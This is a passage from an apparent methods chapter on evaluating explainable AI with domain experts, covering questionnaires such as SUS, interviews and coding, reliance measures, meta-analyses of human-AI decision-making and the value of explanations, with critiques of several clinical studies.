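| System Usability Scale (SUS) | How easy the system seems to use and learn | 0 to 100 | Which part of the interface causes trouble |
| Explanation satisfaction scale | Whether they feel they understand, and whether the explanation seems detailed, complete and useful | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Whether they do understand |
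| System Causability Scale | Whether the explanation helped them understand causes and suits their knowledge and work | 0.2 to 1 | Whether the model uses those causes |
| NASA-TLX | Mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance | 0 to 100 (lower is better) | Whether people worked less because the display was clearer or because they checked less |

The SUS dates from 1986. Brooke, in *SUS*, recalls creating it at the computer maker DEC, where test sessions left only a few minutes for questions. Its ten statements alternate between positive ones, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and negative ones, such as "I found the system very cumbersome to use". People rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researcher subtracts 1 from each rating of a positive statement, subtracts each rating of a negative statement from 5, adds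 up the results and multiplies by 2.5. For a clinician who gives 4 to every odd-numbered (positive) statement and 2 to every even-numbered (negative) one:

SUS = 2.5 × [5 × (4 − 1) + 5 × (5 − 2)] = 2.5 × 30 = 75

A SUS score of 75 is somewhat better than average, since the average across thousands of evaluations is about 68. It does not mean that 75% of users were satisfied or that they completed 75% of their tasks. Brooke chose a scale from 0 to 100 because DEC's managers would grasp it quickly. SUS scores correlate only modestly with how well people perform their tasks.

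Forgetting to reverse the negative statements would turn this clinician's 75 into 50, and such mistakes appear in published papers. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called AICare with 16 clinicians, 13 in nephrology and three in obstetrics. AICare predicts the risk of death for dialysis patients and of preterm birth in pregnancies with more than one baby. It charts each patient's risk over time, ranks the factors behind it, and adds a summary written by a language model. AICare's SUS score was 63.9.

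The paper also lists a score for each statement and labels the negative ones as reversed, so that higher is always better. According to that list, AICare scored 80 for being quick to learn but only 36 on "I needed to learn a lot of things". The ten scores average 57, but the published total is 64. That total comes out exactly if the listed scores for negative statements were not actually reversed and one missing answer counted as zero. The score on "cumbersome" would then be 64 instead of 36, and the paper's conclusion that many clinicians found the interface cumbersome would lose most of its support from the questionnaire. Several clinicians complained in interviews that the risk chart was messy or overwhelming. Interviews are the better source for such problems, since Brooke never meant single statements to diagnose them.

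### Rating the explanation itself

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define explanation satisfaction as how far users feel they understand the system. To check whether their scale separated good explanations from bad ones, they had eight students and junior researchers rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of significance. But the bad explanations were sparse and included irrelevant details as well as some false statements, so the test does not show whether people would rate a detailed, fluent but false explanation poorly.

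The scale's separate items may also reflect a single overall impression. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), ratings of trust, completeness, consistency and feasibility closely followed overall satisfaction across 30 scenarios. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly a questionnaire's items correlate with one another. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) reported an acceptable alpha of 0.74 when ten novices and ten machine learning experts rated the explanations in DashAI, a platform for building models without programming. People can answer the items consistently, and so produce a high alpha, while misunderstanding the model.

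People rate ten statements from 1 to 5 on the System Causability Scale, and the researcher divides the total by 50. In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019) had a doctor apply it to the Framingham tool, which estimates the risk of heart disease. The ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86. All ten statements are positively worded, so answering "agree" throughout gives a score of 0.8, whereas the same answers give only 50 out of 100 on the SUS. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) notes that the evidence for the System Causability Scale's validity comes from one small medical pilot.

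Two of the ten statements need particular care. One is that the data included "all relevant known causal factors", which gives a system a higher score for listing what a doctor expects. The other is that the explanations helped the person understand causality. Most machine learning models learn correlations, as Holzinger and colleagues point out, so a person who agrees with this statement may be mistaken.

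A lower score is not always a bad sign either. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants who intervened in the model's reasoning gave lower scores on five of the statements, including the statement that they found no inconsistencies. Intervening may have revealed inconsistencies that other participants missed.

Workload scores are similarly ambiguous. Clinicians rated their workload at 41.6 with AICare and 47.5 with a static summary of the same records, a statistically significant difference. The static summary had no prediction, so AICare's prediction alone may account for the difference. The reduction was 5.8 points for junior clinicians and 6.0 for senior ones, although the paper describes it as particularly pronounced among junior clinicians.

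### Watching experts work

In a think-aloud session, a person uses the interface while saying what they are looking at and what they expect to happen. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, held such sessions with five clinical psychologists at a Danish online clinic. Under their interview guide, each psychologist was to read an invented patient's record and give an assessment before asking the model which of four treatments it would predict. This order is worth copying, because an assessment given afterward may echo the prediction. Researchers should also avoid explaining the screen, because once they do, they can't tell whether the person could have managed alone. Even a well-run session is somewhat artificial, since thinking aloud takes extra attention.

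Task logs record clicks, time and errors without interrupting anyone. Abarca and colleagues recorded whether people completed each task, and 80% managed to generate and analyze a SHAP explanation. Logs show what people did but not why. In screen recordings from 12 of the AICare participants, nine senior clinicians hovered over points on the risk chart an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for three junior ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the senior clinicians were challenging the model's reasoning. They may have been, but people also hover over charts they find hard to read. Playing the recordings back to the clinicians and asking what they were looking for would help settle this.

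Watching can also reveal needs that experts are unable to describe. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025), a case study presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, followed a Norwegian team for 18 months. The team's model predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers first asked clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians could not say, even when shown mock-ups. The team then tried the system on nine infants with three clinicians, revealing each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. One of the researchers spent 73 hours observing in the clinic.

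The first prediction came without an explanation and agreed with the clinicians, who shrugged. For the second infant, the model predicted a 1% risk, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what the prediction was based on. The developers later watched the clinicians settle a disagreement among themselves by replaying ten seconds of video until all three saw the same sign. This gave the team the idea to graph the predicted risk for each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could replay the parts where it was high.

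The clinicians used the graph for every later infant. They judged the eighth infant's risk to be low, but the model put it at 76%, and one clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?" They watched the video again, assessed the child further and decided to monitor the child more closely, though they still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy. The study does not report whether the model or the clinicians were right. It shows that the graph suited the way these clinicians work, but not that it improved their decisions.

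### Interviewing experts and coding what they say

A semi-structured interview has a fixed list of topics but leaves the interviewer free to follow up on answers. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) turned the explanation satisfaction scale into open questions for 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Each participant saw three explanations of one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure: a SHAP chart, a table of three counterfactuals, and a rule from Anchor. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first.

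To analyze interviews, researchers attach labels called codes to passages in the transcripts. Haas and colleagues started with codes based on the scale, such as "completeness", and added others for topics that came up unprompted. Two researchers independently coded eight of the interviews, resolved their differences and divided up the other seven. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

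α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Their value of 0.815 means that they disagreed about 18% as much as they would have by chance. Researchers need this kind of check for codes they intend to count. Kelly and colleagues deliberately skipped it because they wanted one analyst with a background in AI and another with a background in psychology to contribute different interpretations. That approach can produce useful ideas but not dependable counts.

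Evaluators should count people rather than comments, since one cardiologist can mention the same problem five times. Haas and colleagues report both. For example, six people made eight comments in which they misread the counterfactuals as measurements over time.

Participants' opinions can be wrong even when they are coded reliably. Nine of the 15 commented favorably on the SHAP chart's information about the prediction's accuracy or reliability, but a SHAP chart contains no such information. The wording of questions can encourage such answers. Asking to what extent an explanation improves someone's understanding assumes that it does, while "What does this chart tell you about the patient?" would reveal a misreading. It also helps if the interviewer did not build the system, because people may soften their criticism in front of a developer. One of the two interviewers in this study had worked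 on the prototype.

### What three to ten experts can reveal

Kelly and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that five people are enough to find about 80% of usability problems. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants encounters it is:

Chance of finding the problem = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of users affected | 3 experts | 5 experts | 10 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
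| 50% | 88% | 97% | over 99% |
| 28% | 63% | 81% | 96% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |

The rule therefore holds for problems that affect a little over a quarter of users. Five experts will usually miss a rare problem, even a dangerous one. They can also find only problems that arise in the cases they see, and Haas and colleagues showed everyone the same patient.

Small groups are good at finding three kinds of problem:

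- **Missing information.** Cardiologists and nurses wanted to see normal ranges on the SHAP chart, and changes over time instead of single values.
- **Misread displays.** Besides the six people who took the counterfactuals for a time series, several did not know what a SHAP value was until the interviewer explained it.
- **Poor fit with the work.** An obstetrician wanted AICare to give the risk at particular weeks of pregnancy instead of general advice. Several cardiologists found the counterfactuals medically unsuitable. One warned that a counterfactual with higher hemoglobin might prompt a colleague to give an inappropriate transfusion.

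Noticing the last of these problems requires medical knowledge, so participants must know the actual work. *IXAII* (Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch, 2025) tested an interface that offers LIME, SHAP, Anchor and counterfactual explanations, with separate views for five types of user. The researchers interviewed four lay users and three experts for one to two hours each. Two of the experts wanted more ways for developers to explore the data, and one thought lay users would need more context. These suggestions are useful for the design, but the experts had doctorates in information systems and the model classified iris flowers, so the study contains no evidence about how a doctor or loan officer would use the interface.

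A handful of experts cannot show whether an explanation makes decisions more accurate. Zhu and colleagues had eight clinicians each judge five patients with AICare and five without. The clinicians were right in 29 of 40 judgments with it (72.5%) and 25 of 40 without it (62.5%), a difference of only four answers (p = 0.619). In a simple paired comparison, this would correspond to a 95% confidence interval from about −35 to +55 points, which is compatible with great benefit or serious harm. The clinicians' confidence still rose significantly.

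### When experts prefer the explanation they expected

Ten of the 15 cardiovascular professionals said that the SHAP chart matched their own clinical reasoning. One was pleased that it ranked a familiar marker of heart failure first, as they would have guessed. Two experienced cardiologists had checked the explanations for medical plausibility before the interviews. This kept the discussion realistic, but it also meant the study could not show how clinicians react when a model has learned something medically absurd.

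In that situation, experts can give the unfaithful explanation higher ratings. Suppose finding a, which has the most weight in the earlier hospital model, records that the patient was scanned on a portable machine. Staff use this machine for patients too ill to move, so the model has learned to treat this finding as a warning sign. Clinicians would call a faithful explanation nonsense and prefer the unfaithful one that names b and the familiar warning sign c, which the model ignores. If the team follows their ratings, it will hide the model's fault from the clinicians, who are best able to recognize it.

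However, experts don't always like explanations that match what they already know. The rule from Anchor used two lab values that the cardiologists considered important, but ten of the 15 complained that it told them little new.

An objection that exposes a fault in the model may be the most useful result of the study, if someone investigates it instead of counting it as a low score. Three comments about AICare show why. A chief physician distrusted the system because it gave high priority to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, in a context where this contradicted conventional knowledge. Another doctor was surprised by how much weight it gave sodium and parathyroid hormone, but said this had broadened her thinking. A third pointed out that the written summary flagged a digestive disease although its value in the record was zero.

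The summary was clearly wrong about the patient. The other two comments are harder to classify because AICare takes its importance scores from attention, which is not reliably faithful. The model may have relied on cystatin C less than the screen suggested. If so, retraining it to ignore cystatin C would address the wrong problem.

To tell these possibilities apart, the evaluator can ask experts for their own reasons before showing the explanation, then record each objection with the case and how the expert read the display. If the expert read it correctly, the evaluator can then test whether the model uses the input as shown, for example by changing the input and rerunning the model, and check whether outcome data or medical research supports that use.

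| Did the expert read the display correctly? | Does the model use the input as shown? | Does the evidence support that use? | Record the objection as |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not yet relevant | Not yet relevant | A display problem |
| Yes | No | Not relevant | An unfaithful explanation |
| Yes | Yes | No | A fault in the model |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Something the expert did not know |
| Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unresolved |

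Someone other than the expert who objected should judge the evidence, preferably without knowing which explanation method was used. Ratings of clarity should also be kept separate from ratings of medical agreement, because averaging them would make a clear, faithful explanation of a flawed model look mediocre.

The same checks should cover a sample of the explanations that experts accepted, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation will attract no objections. In the Norwegian study, the graph showed a higher risk near the end of the third infant's video. The clinicians replayed it, noticed a clenched fist and were satisfied that they could compare their observations with what the model had detected. But the graph showed only when the predicted risk rose, and the fist was the clinicians' own explanation. Sporsem and colleagues warn that this kind of display can create an illusion of understanding.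 The team could test the clinicians' explanation by checking whether the predicted risk also rises when infants clench a fist in other videos.

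## Measuring reliance and the quality of decisions

A clinician can praise an explanation in an interview but ignore the model, or distrust the model but follow it because the clinic is busy. To measure how an explanation affects decisions, the evaluator has to record what experts decide with and without it and compare those decisions with the correct answers.

Trust and reliance need separate measures. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as an attitude, the belief that the model will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, the degree to which the model changes what the person decides. Questionnaires can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires observing people's decisions. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both over-reliance,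 which is following the model when it is worse than one's own judgment, and under-reliance, which is not following it when it is better.

### How far experts move toward the advice

When experts give a number, weight of advice is a common measure of reliance:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a sonographer looks at an ultrasound image and estimates that a pregnancy is 200 days along. The model's estimate is 220 days, and her final estimate is 213. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance she moved toward the model's estimate, here 13/20 = 0.65. A value of 0 means she kept her first estimate, 1 means she adopted the model's, and a negative value means she moved away from it.

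The formula gives erratic results when the first estimate is close to the advice. If she had moved from 219 days to just 222, the weight would have been 3. Nicolson and colleagues therefore excluded cases where the first estimate was within a week of the model's.

For yes-or-no decisions, the nearest equivalent is how often experts switch to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. The plain rate of agreement is a poor substitute, because experts often reach the same answer as the model without seeing its output.

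Neither measure shows whether following the model was wise. Nicolson and colleagues propose a definition of appropriate reliance that compares the model's error with the error of the expert's first estimate, then checks whether the expert moved closer to the model. Moving closer is appropriate if the model's error was smaller, and over-reliance if it was not. This definition doesn't need a cutoff for calling an estimate "correct". The table applies it to the same sonographer, with two possible true ages.

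| True age | Error of her first estimate (200) | Model's error (220) | Error of her final estimate (213) | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 215 days | 15 | 5 | 2 | Appropriate reliance |
| 209 days | 9 | 11 | 4 | Over-reliance |

In the second row, moving toward the model cut her error by more than half, because the true age lay between the two estimates. The definition still counts this as over-reliance. It also doesn't account for how far she moved. With a true age of 215, final estimates of 201 and 213 would both count as appropriate reliance, although the first is off by 14 days and the second by 2. The paper acknowledges that the definition is based on whether the behavior was justified, not whether the estimate improved. Evaluators should therefore report this measure alongside the experts' errors.

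### Why more reliance is not the goal

Suppose experts follow a model's advice 80% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong, and explanations raise these figures to 90% and 70%. The experts now rely on the model more, but the gap between the two figures has fallen from 30 points to 20, so they are worse at telling good advice from bad.

The effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is right. The table applies to yes-or-no decisions, in which rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer.

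| Model's accuracy | Experts without explanations | Experts with explanations | Following every recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 66% | 60% |
| 75% | 72.5% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 77% | 84% | 90% |

The explanations do harm with the weakest model but raise the experts' accuracy by 7 points with the strongest, even though the experts become worse at telling right advice from wrong. Reporting only this gain would make the explanations look successful, but telling the experts to follow the model every time would have raised accuracy by 13 points. An evaluator therefore needs to report how often experts followed right and wrong advice separately, along with the model's accuracy on its own.

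In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the two explanations differed mainly in how often people followed wrong advice. Averaging over all cases instead of reporting the separate rates would have hidden most of this difference.

### Ten clinicians and 65 ultrasound images

Nicolson and colleagues tested their measures on nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, a doctor training as a specialist. The clinicians estimated gestational age, or how far along a pregnancy was, from images of the fetal head. Sonographers normally do this by taking measurements such as the head's circumference and looking them up on a growth chart. In the study they had to judge by eye, which they are not trained to do.

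The study had three stages, at least 24 hours apart, with 65 images in each. The clinicians saw only the image in the first stage. The second added the model's estimate, a range of about two weeks, and the third added an explanation. The model was prototype-based, so the explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of training images. Four prototypes covered 80% of the model's reasoning on average.

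| | Image only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Standard deviation of clinicians' errors | 4.3 days | 6.6 days | 4.2 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
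| Confidence in own estimates (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The predictions reduced the average error by 7.8 days (p = 0.008). The explanations reduced it by a further 1.4 days, but this was not significant (p = 0.6), and neither were the changes in reliance and trust.

The paper tests the change in error as if different people had taken part in each stage. It also lists how much each clinician's error changed, and a paired comparison of those changes gives a p-value of about 0.35 and a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The study provides no good evidence that the explanations helped, but it does not rule out a useful benefit. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so a reduction of 4.5 days would have closed most of the gap that remained between the clinicians' error and the model's after they saw its predictions.

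Individual changes also varied widely around the average. With explanations, six clinicians became more accurate and four became less accurate, and the changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. For five of the ten, the paper reports how often their estimates fell within the model's range.

| Clinician (the paper's numbering) | Change in average error | Agreement with prediction only | Agreement with explanation |
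|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.1 days | 49% | 98% |
| 1 | −7.1 days | 29% | 37% |
| 4 | −1.1 days | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | +0.4 days | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | +4.4 days | 97% | 69% |

Clinician 0 said the explanations improved their trust and understanding, and then followed the model almost every time. Clinician 8 said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped revealing its predictions. Since the model was far more accurate than the clinicians, anyone's error would fall if they followed it more and rise if they followed it less, whether or not they had learned anything about individual cases. Clinicians 4 and 6 already agreed with every prediction, and their errors barely changed. Clinician 1's result is harder to explain, because their error fell by a week while their agreement with the model changed little.

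Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (the correlation between the rating and the change in error was −0.74). Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians could tell whether explanations were helping them. But they gave these ratings after the final stage, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. A hospital therefore could not use the result to decide who should see explanations.

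The fixed order of the stages also limits the conclusions. Everyone saw the explanations last, after judging the images twice, so practice could explain the 1.4-day improvement, or fatigue could have hidden a larger one. The order is a smaller problem for the effect of the predictions, because the clinicians' agreement with the model doubled when its estimates appeared. The reliance measures compare estimates made at least a day apart, and a clinician who ignored the model would still give somewhat different answers the second time. Some of those changes would be in the model's direction by chance and would count as reliance. A group that judged the images repeatedly without the model would show how much of this to expect.

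The increase in confidence is less certain than the results suggest. The paper reports a p-value far below 0.001 for the rise between the first two stages, but the test it used cannot give a value below about 0.002 with only ten people. The analysis must have treated the 650 ratings as independent, although ratings by the same person resemble each other. After the explanations, confidence rose by only 0.06 points on a five-point scale, and Nicolson and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have felt more confident because they were doing the task for the third time.

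The participants were realistic, but the task withheld the measurements they normally depend on, so the design was less close to real clinical practice than the paper claims. The result shows how professionals respond to advice on a related task at which they are weak. A sonographer with a measured head circumference would have better grounds for rejecting a bad prediction.

### What other studies of decisions have found

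Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with 861 clinicians in total. About two thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians. For each outcome, the table shows the results of the studies that measured it directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
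| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The figure for decisions is misleading because it includes gains from the AI's prediction. In one study the review cites, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The review reports the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect on diagnosis, but only the last 0.8 points could be due to the explanation, and that difference was not significant. Elsewhere, the review reports that the saliency map had no measurable benefit and that 31% of the decisions clinicians changed because of it were wrong.

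Ud Din and colleagues rated 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias and only eight as having a low risk. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, regardless of its design. The low-risk studies that measured decisions are less encouraging than the totals. Besides the study of neurosurgeons, these include one of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, whose accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. Another followed 45 emergency physicians who saw predictions and saliency maps during routine work with chest X-rays. The physicians did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was accurate.

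The review concludes that explanations based on examples or medical concepts are more promising than saliency maps, but the evidence for this is thin. Its strongest example is a comparison in which counterfactual images led to better understanding, trust and satisfaction than saliency maps, but the review describes the 118 participants as non-experts. In a study of 16 clinicians, showing similar cases did raise accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. However, several clinicians in the ultrasound study found its prototypes confusing, and these are also example-based explanations.

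Only six studies explicitly tested safety. Most of them checked whether explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong predictions, for instance by planting errors. Safety is the least studied outcome in the table and the only one for which fewer than half of the results were positive.

Research outside medicine also finds that people often fail to make the best use of a model. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by a standardized difference of 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, by a standardized difference of 0.23.

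The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. The paper illustrates this with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answers. The ultrasound study fits this pattern, since the clinicians never matched the model's average accuracy.

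In the 2024 meta-analysis, whether the AI provided explanations made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, because experiments with explanations may also have had different tasks and participants from those without. The result is consistent with the small average benefit of 0.09 that Haag found when comparing predictions with and without explanations.

The lack of a benefit may partly reflect how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions where people were told the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better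 by 0.30, although the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate used only 24 effect sizes. Feedback could help people learn which explanations accompany wrong predictions. But none of the experiments varied feedback directly, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible.

A study may underestimate how much an explanation can help experts if it gives no feedback on case outcomes they would learn at work, and may overestimate it if it gives feedback they would rarely get there.

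*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a newer meta-analysis of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (effect size 0.35). This time, people gained more from working with AI in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The analysis was exploratory and has the same weakness as other comparisons between experiments. An explanation from generative AI may also contain facts that help with the task, such as the symptoms of a disease, so people may benefit from it without understanding the model any better.

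### What an ideal decision-maker could gain

An explanation may fail to improve decisions because it is poor or because the task left little room for improvement. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) offer a way to distinguish these causes. They partly motivate their work with the 2024 meta-analysis, but mistakenly describe its 370 effect sizes as 370 studies.

Their method starts by listing the possible actions, the possible facts and what each combination is worth. It then calculates how well an ideal reasoner would do with a given set of information. This reasoner knows how often each fact occurs with each piece of information and always takes the action with the highest expected value.

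Consider a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, a needless biopsy is worth 0, and no biopsy is worth 0.5. A quarter of patients have a 0.9 chance of disease and the rest have a 0.1 chance, so 30% have it overall. An ideal reasoner who cannot tell the patients apart gets 0.3 by ordering a biopsy for everyone and 0.5 by ordering none, so the best available value is 0.5. One who can tell them apart orders a biopsy only for the high-risk quarter:

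0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6

Knowing the patients' details is therefore worth up to 0.1. Now suppose that real doctors, without explanations, order a biopsy for 60% of high-risk and 10% of low-risk patients. Their decisions are worth 0.53 on average. With explanations, they order one for 80% of high-risk patients and still 10% of low-risk ones, which raises the value to 0.55. Guo and colleagues distinguish three values of an explanation:

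| Value | What it measures | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | The most that anyone could gain from using the case information perfectly | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary | How much of that gain people's unaided decisions do not already capture | 0.60 − 0.53 = 0.07 |
| Behavioral | How much people's decisions improve when they receive the explanation | 0.55 − 0.53 = 0.02 |

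The explanation improved the doctors' score by 0.02, and they could still gain another 0.05. If the human-complementary value had been 0.02, that improvement would have been the largest possible. The evaluator can estimate the first value from past cases and the second from a pilot without explanations, before a large group of experts tests an interface.

The theoretic value depends only on the task and on what the outcomes are worth, not on the explanation. It changes if doctors and patients consider a needless biopsy more or less harmful than the example assumes. If forgoing a biopsy is worth 0.7, telling patients apart would raise the expected value by only 0.05, from 0.7 to 0.75. If forgoing it is worth 0.95, even a 0.9 chance of disease would not justify the procedure, and the information would be worthless for this decision. When the right values are in dispute, Guo and colleagues recommend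 repeating the calculation over a range of them. The fraud study that measured lost money instead of accuracy also had to choose how to value outcomes.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who has all the case's inputs and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation. The explanation is calculated from those inputs and that prediction, so it adds no information about the patient. In the earlier hospital model, an ideal reasoner who sees findings a, b and c already knows how often patients with those findings are ill, and a SHAP bar of +0.25 for finding a does not change that. By the same argument, the prediction also adds nothing if the reasoner has every input the model used.

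Real doctors do not know all these frequencies and cannot weigh dozens of findings at once. An explanation can still help them, despite the proof, by making useful information easier to notice or by showing that a prediction is poorly supported. The proof does imply that any benefit has to come from overcoming a human limitation, and a developer should be able to say which one.

The proof also assumes that the uncertain fact is about the case and that the reasoner knows how the explanation is calculated. The conclusion may not hold if the uncertainty is about the model. For example, an auditor who reasons perfectly but does not know how a company trained its model could still learn something from an explanation computed from the model's internal workings.

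The ideal reasoner's performance is difficult to estimate for images or text. Every scan is unique, so a calculation based on past cases could match each scan to its known outcome and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases, but the benchmark is then for a reasoner who sees only the groups, and a person who sees the full image could in principle outperform it. Guo and colleagues advise also showing the grouped information to people in user studies, which would be hard with a real diagnostic interface.

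Guo and colleagues tried the method on hospital records, using signs of heart dysfunction and the values from the biopsy example. Using the case information perfectly was worth about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the baseline. LIME, SHAP and two kinds of example each contained much less useful information on their own than the full case. No doctors took part. The researchers derived the "human" decisions by applying rules to radiology reports, so the demonstration shows how to do the calculation but not what doctors would gain.

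### Random heatmaps and simulated auditors

Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed two earlier experiments. In the first, people tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews. Some saw the words that mattered most to the model, some saw similar reviews, and some saw ten words highlighted at random.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap from the model | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
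| Similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Random heatmap | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

The random heatmap, a placebo explanation, improved performance by 7 points, compared with 10 for the real heatmap. Guo and colleagues say that all three explanations reliably improved performance, but they do not report a test of the 3-point difference between the two heatmaps, and the intervals for the two overlap. The content of the real heatmap may therefore have contributed little or nothing to the improvement.

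People were poor at detecting deception unaided, so there was a lot of room for improvement. If the model is more accurate than the people, anything that makes them follow it more often, even random highlighting, will raise their accuracy.

In the second experiment, people classified product reviews as positive or negative. None of the four kinds of explanation, including those written by experts, changed accuracy by more than 2 points. The method showed that most of the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already contained, which may explain the result. Guo and colleagues say a pilot could have predicted this disappointing result, although they did their own analysis after the results were known.

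In their final example, a model audit, they trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, then asked auditors which model had produced a piece of text. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns that people may be able to describe. Showing auditors the top pattern did not improve their accuracy, while showing the top five raised it by 4 points. Most of the useful information was already in the top three, so the auditors were not making full use of it.

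Guo and colleagues simulated these auditors with a language model, Qwen3-14B, which had also written the descriptions of the patterns, so it was reading its own wording. The results may show something about how that model uses explanations, but they are not evidence that human auditors would do the same. The paper's suggestion to train auditors to use the information better needs to be tested with people.

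### Whether people have a claim to a true account

Guo and colleagues argue that explanations are valuable insofar as they improve decisions, and that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving human understanding. By that standard, the random heatmap was about two thirds as valuable as the real one. One can object that people affected by a decision are entitled to a true account of it even if the account does not improve anyone's choices.

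A 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court shows this disagreement in practice. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The agency later gave her information, including a score, that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was "contrary to the facts" and asked the EU court what the agency had to tell her.

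In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand, so handing over a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. The court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The agency claimed to have given certain data about her equal weight. If the assessment behind the refusal had worked differently, the agency had to explain how that assessment reached its result.

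The ruling's phrase "actually applied" means much the same as "faithfulness", a word the ruling does not use. A clear and convincing account of some other calculation would not satisfy the ruling. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the ruling as settling a dispute among legal scholars over whether EU data protection law contains a right to an explanation.

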